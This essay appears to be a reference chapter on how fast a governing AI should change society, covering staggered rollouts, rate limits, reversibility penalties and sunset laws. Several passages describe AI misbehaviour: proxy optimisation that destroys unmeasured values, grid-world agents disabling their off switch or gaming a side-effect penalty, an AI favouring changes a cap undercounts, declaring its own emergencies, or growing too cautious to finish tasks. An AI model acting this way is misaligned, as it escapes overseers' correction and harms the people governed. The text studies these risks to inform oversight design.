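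The need for a comparison group can overturn the result for reversible adoption. In the example with a 30 per cent chance of harm, suppose the chance of detecting the harm is 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of people who have adopted. Detection is then certain at half adoption and impossible at zero or full adoption. The best first step is about 52 per cent, even though adoption is fully reversible. Going straight to full adoption would yield 0.19 instead of 0.68, because nobody would be left for comparison.

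Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, model a government that pushes some quantity, such as greenhouse gases or infections, to levels nobody has tried before. Crossing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe, but only after a random delay. They compare this to skating on thin ice, where the first crack comes before the ice breaks.

A government in this position never knows whether it is safe, even after it has stopped expanding. Liski and Salanié call the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe the "legacy of the past". This probability falls as years pass without a catastrophe, and it is higher after a recent, rapid expansion than after an old, slow one. Suppose an expansion had a 10 per cent chance of triggering a catastrophe that takes ten years on average to arrive, with the same chance of arriving each year until it does. If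 a governing AI completed the expansion over the past year and nothing has gone wrong, the legacy is still 9.6 per cent. If it reached the same level steadily over the past 20 years, also with nothing going wrong, the legacy is 4.6 per cent, about half as high.

A higher legacy can call for more caution or less, depending on whether retreating would make a coming catastrophe less severe. If it would, the government should pull back, wait while the legacy falls, and then expand again, possibly beyond the level where it started. In a pandemic, for instance, it might impose a lockdown that protects hospitals and later allow infections to rise. But if retreating would do little to reduce the damage, a higher legacy is a reason to expand further and enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, and it follows from the same logic as retreating. A governing AI might reach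 this conclusion whenever it judged a harm to be both likely and unavoidable, so its overseers would want to check that judgement with particular care.

Their model has latency but no detection delay, because everybody sees the catastrophe when it comes. A small loss of earnings could begin years before anybody notices it, so the absence of observed harm would be even weaker evidence of safety than it is in their model.

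### Which harms call for waiting

Waiting works best for harms that scientists can discover without exposing the public. Rowland and Molina worked out the danger of CFCs from chemistry, and toxicologists can test a food additive before shops sell it. The Acemoglu and Lensman assumption fits such cases reasonably well as long as somebody pays for the research, because a government that postponed the additive without studying it would learn nothing about its harms.

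Deploying a system to learn about its harms works best when those harms appear quickly, can be traced to their cause, and stop when people stop using the system. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users caused this kind of harm. Delaying its release would have helped only if OpenAI had used the extra time to run different tests.

Early results from use can mislead in either direction. Gans uses the example of generative AI in schools, which might make assessment harder and discourage students at first but later offer them personal tuition. A government that judged it on the first year might ban something useful. Gans also describes a social media algorithm that looks harmless in the short term but changes behaviour more widely once everyone uses it.

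For harms that come from use but take years to appear, neither waiting nor going ahead is right by itself. The staggered rollout described earlier combines the two, since some schools use the reading course while others wait. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose something similar for AI, in which a regulator chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, in *Regulation with Experimentation*, analyse a combination of tests before approval and continued learning afterwards, with withdrawal if enough bad news accumulates. In both schemes, a limited trial can reveal a harm only if it lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. A trial of six months, the minimum pause that an open letter from AI researchers requested in 2023, could not show the reading course's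 effect on wages.

Some harms, such as the reading course's tiny yearly loss per pupil, are too small for even a long trial to detect reliably. If neither waiting nor use can reveal a harm, delay and experiment have no value, and the decision is a bet on whether the expected benefits exceed the expected damage. The fertiliser harms the lake only when nearly every farm uses it, so the best approach is probably to expand its use in steps, pausing after each one long enough for changes in the water to appear.

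### From one technology to a governing AI

Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, ask how fast a society should adopt a single technology, so applying their results to a governing AI is an extension. The extension fits best when people are deciding how much authority to give the AI, since they might let it run one city or one area of policy before giving it a country. But Gans's argument for speed would apply only if people could take that authority back, which would become harder as the AI replaced more officials.

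Both models fit less closely when the AI itself is choosing among policies. In the models, a government that sees a signal of harm knows what to give up. A governing AI that had made 1,000 changes might not know which one to withdraw, and withdrawing them all would sacrifice the useful ones. Learning by use is therefore a much stronger argument for bold trials of a few changes at a time than for making a thousand at once.

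Both models also rely on a planner who weighs benefits and damage correctly. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a private firm, by contrast, adopts the technology too early if it bears only part of the damage from a disaster, and that the firms that do the most harm to society may be among the first to adopt. An AI that slightly undervalued some kind of harm would make the same mistake. In Gans's irreversible example, an AI that overrated the benefit by a tenth would start with 69 per cent adoption instead of 59 per cent. It would believe it was experimenting cautiously, and its only error would be in its values.

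## Would limits on the speed of change help?

A rate limit is a cap on how much a controller may change in a given time. It helps if people use the extra time to notice mistakes and correct the AI's goals. If nobody corrects the goals, a slower AI reaches the same bad result later. A limit can also do harm, because it may slow the corrections too.

### An AI that pursues part of what people value

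*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things and an AI whose goal includes only some of them. All of these things depend on the same limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. They tell the AI to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The true value of the site is the sum of all four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space.

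Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The AI then raises the first pair equally at the expense of the second pair:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | The AI's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The AI does good at first because revenue and engagement are scarce. Beyond 5, each gain does more harm than good, but the AI's score keeps rising. These starting values are invented, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the site eventually lost value whichever two attributes the designers chose.

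The loss stops at 14.1 here because the AI gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero. Theorem 2 in the paper covers cases where an AI can always gain a little more by taking from what it ignores. Full optimisation then ends below any level of value you care to name, if two conditions hold:

- Going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of value u, the set of achievable states worth at least u must be compact, which means closed and bounded.
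- At least one of the things the AI ignores can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

Diminishing returns are a common reason the first condition holds. The result doesn't depend on the AI's method, and it applies even if the AI's goal omits only one thing that people value. A guaranteed minimum for everything outside the goal would limit the loss, but people would have to know what to protect. The theorem concerns only where the optimisation ends, so it can't be used to predict when the loss would occur.

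Leaving something out is much worse than giving it slightly the wrong weight. If the website's AI counted all four attributes but gave revenue and engagement 10 per cent too much weight, it would still reach a true value of 19.98 out of a possible 20. The theorem can still apply to the AI behind the reading course, even though its error is of this milder sort. An AI that relies on measurements gives no weight to a harm until someone measures or predicts it, so until then the pupils' lost earnings are in effect missing from its goal.

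In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed goal defined by outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, whereas simple or random behaviour is safe. Under those conditions, limiting the AI's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. Limiting its speed might not prevent the catastrophe, because a slow AI might find the same extreme strategy as a fast one and only take longer to carry it out.

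### Correcting the AI as it goes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person step in at regular intervals. Each time, the person looks at the world and keeps the goal, replaces it or switches the AI off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the AI might destroy a huge amount of something outside its goal for a tiny gain in its score. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately.

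They therefore also assume that the AI is efficient. It may reduce the website's diversity, for instance, but only to increase revenue or engagement, and by no more than that increase requires.

With an efficient AI, people can make progress by telling it to pursue whatever they currently lack most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by sensitivity, the value that a little more of something adds, divided by the resources it uses up. On the website, the scarcest attributes have the highest sensitivity. Theorem 3 shows that if the AI pursues the most sensitive attributes, a rise in its score is a real improvement as long as the world stays close enough to where it started. Proposition 4 turns this into a speed limit:

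speed × interval between corrections ≤ safe distance

On the website, we can measure distance as the straight line between two sets of the four values. From the starting point in the table, the AI can move about 4.5 units before revenue or engagement could become as plentiful as diversity or well-being. It can therefore safely move about 4.5 units a year if people correct it once a year, or about 54 units a year if they correct it every month.

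The safe distance shrinks as the website improves. It is only 1.3 units by the time revenue and engagement have each reached 4, because the scarce things are no longer very scarce. A fixed speed limit would therefore be too strict at the beginning or too loose near the end.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- At each correction, people see the whole current state of the world, including everything they left out of the AI's goal.
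- They know which things they lack most, and their preferences don't change.
- Small changes have small effects, so there are no tipping points.
- The AI is efficient and never exceeds the speed limit.
- The AI accepts every correction and does nothing to stop people from making one.

An honest governing AI might well accept corrections, but when harm is diffuse, people may not notice that a correction is needed. If nobody can see that well-being has become scarce, nobody will tell the AI to restore it.

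Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an AI that leaves everything outside its goal unchanged. This AI needs no speed limit, because nothing people value can get worse while its score rises. With regular corrections, and under the other assumptions, this approach eventually reaches the best possible state. But engineers would have to make the AI hold constant many things that nobody has written down, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult.

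### When people see the world late

The next step is an extension made for this reference, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not prove it. Suppose people see the world as it was d years ago. Just before each correction, the AI is still following instructions based on a state that is out of date by d years plus the whole interval. The condition becomes:

speed × (interval + d) ≤ safe distance

The safe distance here has to be the one within which the ranking of what people lack most stays the same, because the AI starts each interval from a state that nobody has seen. The figure of 4.5 units for the website already meets this stricter test. It gives the following speed limits, in units a year:

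| How often people correct the AI | Current information | Information one year old | Information ten years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.41 |
| Every month | 54 | 4.1 | 0.44 |
| Every day | 1,600 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

More frequent corrections allow a much faster AI when its information is current, but when the information is ten years old, daily corrections raise the speed limit by only a tenth compared with yearly ones. The website's best state is 6.3 units from its starting point, so the AI would need at least 14 years to get there, and longer in practice because the safe distance shrinks along the way.

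A government could not look up these numbers, since nobody has a unit for measuring how far a whole society has moved. The condition is more useful for comparing policies. If a harm takes ten times as long to show, changes that might cause it should go roughly ten times as slowly. Near a tipping point, the limit should tighten faster as the delay grows, because the safe rate of drift falls with the cube of the delay.

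### How a limit can cause overshoot

A rate limit can also reduce the swings that late information causes. In the budget example with a four-year delay, the AI's corrections made the deficit swing ever more widely. If the law let the AI change the deficit by at most $10 billion a year, no later swing could exceed $40 billion, because the AI would push in the wrong direction for at most four years once the budget balanced. But closing the original gap would take ten years instead of two.

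In that example, the AI can reverse direction as soon as its figures tell it to. A limit does harm when old instructions have to finish before new ones can start. Suppose the AI sets a target for a tax rate, and the law lets the actual rate move towards the target by no more than 2 percentage points a year. The AI wants the tax to rise and fall with an eight-year business cycle. If it asks for a large swing, the actual rate is still climbing towards the old target when the AI starts to lower it:

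| Swing the AI wants, either side of normal | Swing it gets | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 points | none |
| 5 points | 4 points | 10 months |
| 10 points | 4 points | 18 months |
| 20 points | 4 points | 21 months |

Engineers call this delay phase lag, because the response follows the same cycle as the command but runs behind it. When the limit applies nearly all the time, the lag is

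lag = (length of cycle / 360°) × arccos(swing allowed / swing wanted)

The limit has no effect unless the AI attempts a swing of more than about 2.5 points. Beyond that it adds a delay, which reaches most of a year for a 5-point swing. The AI may respond to the delay by attempting larger changes, which increases the delay further.

Pilots have crashed because of this effect. In a modern fighter, a computer turns the pilot's stick movements into commands for the control surfaces, the moving panels that steer the aircraft. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes the crash of a JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, during a display at the Stockholm Water Festival. The pilot rolled sharply to level the wings, and his commands required the surfaces to move faster than they could. The delay between moving the stick and the aircraft's pitch response rose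 from less than 100 milliseconds to about 800. The pilot ejected 5.9 seconds into the incident, and nobody on the ground was hurt.

On 25 April 1992, an American YF-22 prototype began to pitch up and down about 40 feet above a runway and hit the ground after four or five swings. Its tail surfaces were moving at their maximum speed almost throughout. The National Research Council traced the trigger to the flight software, which made the aircraft much more sensitive to the stick when the pilot raised the landing gear. The speed limits on the tail surfaces contributed to the accident but do not fully explain it. The council also found that control surfaces had reached their speed limits in most of the severe oscillations for which flight recordings existed.

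The Gripen's limits were partly a safety measure. According to the Saab engineers Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen (1997), in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen*, the software capped the speed of commands so that the hydraulics would never reach their own limit. But when commands hit the cap, the resulting lag sharply reduced the aircraft's margin of stability.

Gradual testing can miss this danger. The US Navy tested an F-14 with a backup control system that cut the top speed of its tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees a second. The test team approached a tanker aircraft in stages, and the F-14 handled well until it was about five feet from the refuelling basket. As soon as its probe touched the basket, the F-14 pitched so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail. The pilot had needed larger and more precise movements for the last few feet, and the speed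 limit suddenly began to affect how the aircraft handled.

Nguyen, Lowenberg and Neild (2021), in *Effect of Actuator Saturation on Pilot-Induced Oscillation*, found a similar problem in a model of the X-15 rocket plane. Without a rate limit, the aircraft became unstable only when the pilot's gain exceeded 7.1. With a limit of 15 degrees a second, a large enough disturbance could start a lasting oscillation at a gain of only 2.4. Small disturbances still died away, so the aircraft would have seemed safe in calm conditions. A rate limit on a governing AI could likewise work well for years and then fail in the first big crisis.

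These aircraft swung within seconds, and their control surfaces had physical limits that laws don't have. But the added delay comes from limiting how fast a system can respond, not from aerodynamics, so it could occur in any government that changes its targets faster than it is allowed to move towards them.

Better design can remove much of the delay. An ordinary actuator keeps moving at full speed until it catches up with the command. The software in Hess and Snell (1997), *Flight Control System Design with Rate Saturating Actuators*, instead follows a reversal as soon as the new command comes within the speed limit, without finishing the old movement. In one simulation this cut the added delay from 0.55 to 0.12 seconds, though the system performed slightly worse when no limit applied. Saab also changed the Gripen's software, and Flight International reported that this eliminated the delay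 when a pilot quickly reverses the stick.

The equivalent for a governing AI would be to cancel unfinished changes when the evidence turns against them. If the AI has approved 10,000 changes and the law lets it introduce 100 a week, the last will take effect almost two years after its approval. A limit that forced the AI to work through the whole queue would keep adding to the harm after everybody knew about it.

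### Should the AI be able to withdraw changes faster?

The aircraft cases suggest that a speed limit should be tightest for changes that are likely to become entrenched and looser for withdrawing a change. For example, the AI might have to take ten years to introduce a reading course nationwide but be free to stop it within a week.

Sudden withdrawal can still do harm. The National Research Council describes how an autopilot can hide a growing problem until it disconnects and leaves the pilots with an aircraft they can hardly control. It cites the crash of an ATR 72 airliner at Roselawn, Indiana, in October 1994. Investigators thought ice had impaired the aircraft's sideways control while the autopilot masked the change. Once the autopilot disconnected, the pilots never regained stable flight. A governing AI that had managed hospital staffing for ten years could leave a similar problem if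 people switched it off overnight.

The AI should therefore have less freedom to withdraw a change as people come to depend on it. It could simply stop the reading course in the first months. After 20 years, schools would need time to find teachers and textbooks for a replacement.

Lawmakers would also need to define a withdrawal narrowly. Abolishing a 50-year-old safety rule is formally a withdrawal, but it is a new policy for anyone who grew up with the rule. A limit that exempted every repeal would not have applied to the plan to abolish about half of some 200,000 American federal rules.

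Fast withdrawal also makes false alarms harmful. If a good policy takes ten years to introduce and one mistaken warning ends it in a week, starting again could take another ten years. The law could avoid this by letting the AI resume the policy at once from the stage it had reached before the false alarm.

### Smaller steps when effects are uncertain

Economists have a separate argument for caution about the size of each step. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) showed that the best policy is different when governments are unsure how strongly their actions will work.

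Suppose a government wants to close a gap g, such as a shortfall in employment. One unit of policy closes b of the gap on average, but the true effect varies around b with a standard deviation of σ. If the government takes a step of size x and wants the smallest expected squared miss, it has to minimise

(bx − g)² + σ²x²

The first term is the miss it expects, and the second is the extra risk from not knowing the policy's strength. The best step is

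x = (g / b) × 1 / (1 + σ²/b²)

A government certain of the effect would take a step of g/b. The best step is 80 per cent of that size if the uncertainty, σ, is half the average effect, 50 per cent if the two are equal, and 20 per cent if the uncertainty is twice the average effect. It makes sense to stop short because closing the last part of the gap brings the least benefit, while a larger step always adds risk.

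The formula covers a single decision, so it doesn't show how soon the next step should follow. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the argument to decisions made over time and finds that gradual adjustment is best. The Bank of England's *monetary policy and uncertainty* describes research by Bank staff on whether the same uncertainty should make interest rates respond more slowly or smoothly.

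Brainard's principle has several exceptions. Uncertainty about outside events, such as next year's harvest, doesn't justify a smaller step if the government's actions don't affect that uncertainty. If a policy tends to work best when outside events are at their worst, the best step can be larger than g/b, because the policy also acts as insurance. The formula assumes that the gap won't grow, but a debt or an epidemic can outgrow a cautious response. The government also learns less about how a policy works from a small step.

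A governing AI might avoid the limit on size by spreading its effort over many policies. If the uncertainty about each policy equals its average effect, a single policy should close half the gap. Ten such policies with unrelated errors could close 91 per cent, because their errors would partly cancel. But if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all came from the same AI's model of the economy, the figure would drop to 65 per cent.

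The formula also counts only misses on the government's own target. A step may also have side effects on other things, such as pupils' later pay. That risk grows with the size of the step, so the best step would be even smaller.

### What a speed limit costs

A limit that applies equally to every change delays the good ones as much as the bad ones. Suppose any harm takes ten years to detect, and the law makes the AI introduce each change evenly over those ten years instead of all at once. During that time, people experience on average half the harm from its mistakes and half the benefit from its successes. If the AI's changes do more good than harm overall, the limit leaves people worse off during the decade.

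A limit on a mostly beneficial AI is worth having only if it does more than reduce exposure. It might keep a lake or a bank below a tipping point, or leave some schools without the course for comparison. It might also give people time to redirect the AI, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. In the economic models of gradual adoption, going slowly also helps people avoid getting stuck with a dangerous technology. But a slower rollout makes a steady harm harder to see, so by the earlier trend calculation, cutting the speed to an eighth only halves the loss by the time the harm is detected.

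Emergencies are a more serious difficulty. If a problem of size x grows at rate a, and the law allows the AI to reduce it by at most m per year, the problem grows out of control once x is larger than m/a. Suppose infections double every week and the AI may isolate at most 1,000 infected people a week. Once there are more than about 1,400 cases, the outbreak grows faster than the AI can contain it, even with perfect information.

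The law could suspend the limit in emergencies, but somebody other than the AI would have to declare them, because an AI that could declare its own emergencies would have no real limit. Emergency measures should also expire automatically, because people may come to depend on them before anyone has checked for slow harms. Even an independent body will sometimes lift the limit unnecessarily. The American swine flu programme of 1976, for example, responded to an emergency that never arrived.

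A country that limits its governing AI might also fall behind one that doesn't, especially in weapons or in industries where the first company to grow large keeps its lead. It has much less to lose from revising its school curriculum slowly. It could even benefit from watching the faster country's pupils grow up, since a harm would show up in their wages before most of its own pupils had studied the new curriculum. A government worried about rivals could therefore keep strict limits on schools, diets and family law while allowing more speed in trade or defence, but the fastest changes would then be in areas where mistakes might be very dangerous. An agreement on limits between countries would be better, but inspectors would have to check software settings as well as published laws.

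### What a cap would have to count

A limit on the size of each action is easy to write, but it gives little protection against a small bias that pushes every decision the same way. If the law forbids any single change that could lower average income by more than 0.05 per cent, the AI could still make 1,000 changes that each lower it by 0.01 per cent. Each change would be legal, but together they would cut average income by about 10 per cent. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3 per cent.

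The cap would have to cover the total amount of change whose effects nobody has yet had time to see. If changes arrive at a steady rate, the total is

unproven change = rate of change × time until harm could be measured

Suppose the law says no more than 20 per cent of the population may be living with any one unproven change. Harm from the reading course takes nine years to appear and be detected, so the AI could extend the course to about 2.2 per cent of people a year. If the effects of a new tax letter were clear within three months, the AI could send it to 20 per cent of people every three months, a rate of 80 per cent a year. The same rule would allow very different speeds, depending on how quickly people could learn of a mistake. It would not protect against a harm too small for anyone ever to detect.

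To enforce such a rule, officials would need a running record of several things:

- how many people each change reaches, how strongly, and for how long
- which changes affect the same people or the same outcome, since 50 small changes to diet may put the same hearts at risk
- changes by every copy of the AI and every agency that acts on its advice
- emergency measures, which should use up part of the later allowance
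- changes in both directions, so that a tax rise and a tax cut don't cancel out in the record while families and companies adjust to both

Withdrawals would need a separate allowance, or an AI that had used up its limit could not correct a mistake.

Officials could count people, money and rules fairly easily, but these counts are imperfect measures of how much a society has changed. Changing the formula banks use to score loans might alter one line of regulation but affect everyone who borrows. An AI working under the cap would look for changes that achieve the most per unit counted, so it would tend to favour those whose effects the count understates. It could do this without any dishonesty, just as the website's AI reduced well-being because nobody had included it in the score.

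## Would a requirement that changes be reversible help?

A reversibility requirement would let a governing AI make a change only if someone could later restore the earlier state or an equally good one. This helps against slow harms only if people can still undo the change when they discover the harm, perhaps years later. Its value therefore depends on whether people can restore the earlier state, how difficult or expensive that would be, and how long they can do so.

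### Replacing a court system

Suppose a governing AI closes the civil courts and sends disputes to an automated service that decides each case in a day. The service slightly favours whichever side keeps better written records. Tenants and casual workers learn that small claims fail and stop bringing them, so some landlords and employers begin to cheat a little more. If the extra cheating takes three years to begin, economists need another five to distinguish it from chance, and reopening the courts takes one more, the courts reopen nine years after they closed.

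Going back would be easy on the first day. But suppose 8 per cent of the remaining judges retire or settle into other work each year, and the old courts need at least 600 to function:

| Years since the switch | Former judges available | State of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | none |
| 3 | 779 | begins |
| 6 | 606 | growing, but undetected |
| 8 | 513 | detected |
| 9 | 472 | courts due to reopen |

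The number of judges drops below 600 soon after the sixth year, almost two years before anyone detects the harm. A lawyer who called the change reversible on the first day would have been right at the time. A useful requirement would have to apply this test instead:

undoing period > total delay

The undoing period is how long people could still restore the old arrangement, or an equally good one, without sacrificing more than they would accept. A government could lengthen it by paying judges to stay available, or shorten the total delay by measuring the harm sooner. Keeping the old courts open for a randomly chosen tenth of cases would help with both, because it would keep some judges in practice and provide a comparison group.

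But nobody knows the total delay for a harm nobody suspects. By the dates given earlier, the delay was 46 years for CFCs, 63 for leaded petrol and 120 for asbestosis in Britain, so a ten-year undoing period would have been too short for all three. If a harm is too small for anyone to detect, no undoing period is long enough.

### Undoing one change among thousands

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) studies what AI agents do to files, databases and accounts. It sets three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Almost any law fails the last condition, because people act on laws. A governing AI could therefore rarely restore the past exactly. It would usually have to offer something "equally good", and somebody would have to judge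 whether it was.

Their experiments also show that undoing a change can do damage. An agent edited a file, and then somebody else edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy wiped out the later edit in all four test files. A more careful method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit. When both had edited the same line, this method left the file unchanged. Reopening the old courts would raise the same problem, since people would have bought houses and settled inheritances based on nine years of automated rulings.

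The problem grows with the number of changes. Suppose a governing AI makes 1,000 changes a month, and each new change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of relying directly on any particular earlier one. Undoing a change also disturbs every later change that relies on it, directly or through other changes. On average, undoing a change would disturb about 20 later ones after three months, 300 after six months and 4,500 after a year. At 100 changes a month, it would take ten years to reach 4,500.

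These rates are invented, and nobody has measured real ones. But the calculation suggests that acting faster can shorten the undoing period without changing latency. The AI might redraft 4,500 laws in an afternoon, but the people living under them couldn't adapt that quickly.

### Penalising the loss of options

Researchers have tried to build a preference for reversible actions into AI systems themselves. The best-known proposals, from 2018 and 2019, concern reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. The designers subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent disrupts its surroundings, so they don't have to list everything it should leave alone.

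Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base the penalty on which states of the world the agent can still reach. R(x; y) measures how easily it can get from state x to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain and, in some versions, immediate. The penalty is

average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

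The baseline is the state used for comparison. The penalty grows with the number of states the agent makes harder to reach. The designers multiply it by a constant, β, which sets how much disruption a reward can justify. β should be low enough that an agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, but high enough that it will walk around a vase when crossing a room.

A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred, but not in proportion to the damage. In a world that contains only 100 vases, each either whole or permanently broken, breaking the first vase rules out half of all possible states and gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all 100 gives a penalty of just under 1.

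Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in tiny grid worlds and found that the choice of baseline could cause bad behaviour:

- With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person from eating it. It was penalising a change that somebody else wanted to make.
- With a world in which the agent had never acted as the baseline, some versions rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. This returned the world to the baseline and ended the penalty.
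- Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step avoided both problems.

A governing AI with the first baseline might obstruct citizens' own reforms. With the second, it might rescue a failing bank, take the credit and then let the bank fail.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. For an action a in state s, the agent's adjusted reward is

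R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(s, nothing)

R is the ordinary reward, λ sets the level of caution, and Qᵢ is the most the agent could achieve on goal i after taking the action or after doing nothing.

Suppose the AI in the court example considers three other goals: settling disputes cheaply, training lawyers and keeping the public's trust. It could score 10 on each if it did nothing, but 13, 5 and 9 after replacing the courts. The changes add up to 9, and the scores for doing nothing add up to 30. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty is 0.67 × 9/30, or about 0.20, so the AI replaces the courts only if doing so adds more than that to its main reward. Turner and colleagues penalise gains, such as the rise from 10 to 13, as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off gains the ability to pursue almost any goal.

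They then tested the method in five grid worlds:

| Agent | Crate not stuck in corner | Person unharmed | Off switch left working | Rescued vase left safe | Pallet not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, "never acted" baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, no planning ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
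| Attainable utility, planning nine steps ahead | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

As few as five other goals, chosen at random, were enough to prevent side effects. This suggests that an agent can protect goals its designers never thought of by preserving its ability to pursue many arbitrary ones. With λ above 1, however, the agent became so cautious that it never finished its task.

The method has weaknesses against slow harm. The version without planning disabled its off switch because the penalty missed an effect that came one step later. The version that succeeded had a perfect model of a world where everything important happened within nine steps, whereas a governing AI would have to forecast effects many years ahead.

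Thinly spread harm would also incur very little penalty. If a pupil could otherwise earn $2 million over a lifetime, the $500 loss from the reading course would reduce that by 0.025 per cent. The penalty would also miss accumulated harm if each action were compared only with doing nothing at that step. Each comparison would start from whatever the earlier actions left behind, so the thousandth small reduction in people's incomes would be penalised no more than the first.

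Dependence on the AI makes the comparison with inaction even less useful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing means crashing, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Once a governing AI ran the hospitals and the power grid, doing nothing would be a disaster, and almost anything it did might look harmless by comparison.

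### From grid worlds to working agents

Research since then has moved towards language models that use software tools. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extended attainable utility preservation to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and ranked it above the agent's ordinary task. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted it to language-model agents. Their method adjusts the agent's caution after observed failures, so an unobserved harm would not make the agent more careful.

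Other researchers check each action before the agent takes it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) look for a sequence of steps that would undo an action, and they block the action if it seems too hard to reverse. They treat reversibility as a matter of degree. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines an effect as reversible if the agent could undo it by itself within agreed limits on time and cost.

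In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) studied what happens when users change their instructions halfway through a task. An agent can delete a file it has created or cancel a ticket for a fee, but it can't take back a settled payment. If the new instructions conflict with something irreversible, even a much more capable agent can't satisfy them fully. Zhai and colleagues had agents go back to just before the earliest conflicting action and redo only the work after it. In 1,008 runs, this worked about as well as starting again, which threw away 14.6 times as many completed steps.

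That method relies on knowing which actions to undo, which the overseers of a governing AI might not know after a slow harm.

Deciding what counts as reversible is difficult even for software. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list covers 536 tools, 203 of which change something, and classes 115 of those as irreversible. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the list. In 67 of the other 73, the reviewer classed the action as harder to undo than the list did. The review was not an independent test, but if people disagree this often about whether deleting a file or closing a browser tab can be undone, they would probably disagree more about reforming a pension system.

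### Laws that expire

Human institutions have long used temporary rules. A sunset clause, for example, sets a date on which a law expires unless lawmakers renew it, whereas a law normally continues until somebody repeals it.

How often such laws actually end varies a great deal. Texas has reviewed its state agencies in this way since 1977. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, 603 reviews have led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright, and another 54 whose work it transferred or merged. That is about 16 abolitions per 100 reviews, so most bodies survived, although some were never eligible for abolition. In 2025, for example, the state continued its prison department for 12 years. The reviews still had effects beyond abolition, since about 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations since 2001 have become law.

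By contrast, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that most of the temporary Israeli laws he studied did expire. Temporary laws rose from about 3 per cent of all new laws in the first parliament to 15 per cent in the nineteenth. One possible reason for the difference is that Texas reviews permanent agencies with staff and clients who want them to continue, while a temporary law may deal with a problem that passes.

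Politicians also use expiry dates for other purposes. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) counts more than 100 American tax provisions with expiry dates at the start of this century. Lawmakers used them partly because budget rules made temporary tax cuts look cheaper. Congress renewed some of the most important provisions at the end of 2010. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that a bill is more likely to pass if it has a sunset clause. A promise that every change by a governing AI could be reversed might similarly persuade people to approve riskier ones.

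Renewal can also become a formality. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) found that sunset clauses in emergency laws often fail to prompt a serious review. Few members may attend the debate, and those who do may have little time or poor information. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes that sunset laws work best when lawmakers must actively choose to renew a law and the threat of expiry is believable.

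The timing of a review matters as much as the review itself. According to the Mercatus Center, American states typically allow four to twelve years between reviews. If the reading course came up for renewal after four years, lawmakers would see higher test scores and no harm, because the first effect on wages would still be two years away. Australia cancels most government regulations after ten years unless officials exempt them or postpone the date. Ten years would be just long enough for the course if economists could detect its harm in the ninth year, as the original example assumed.

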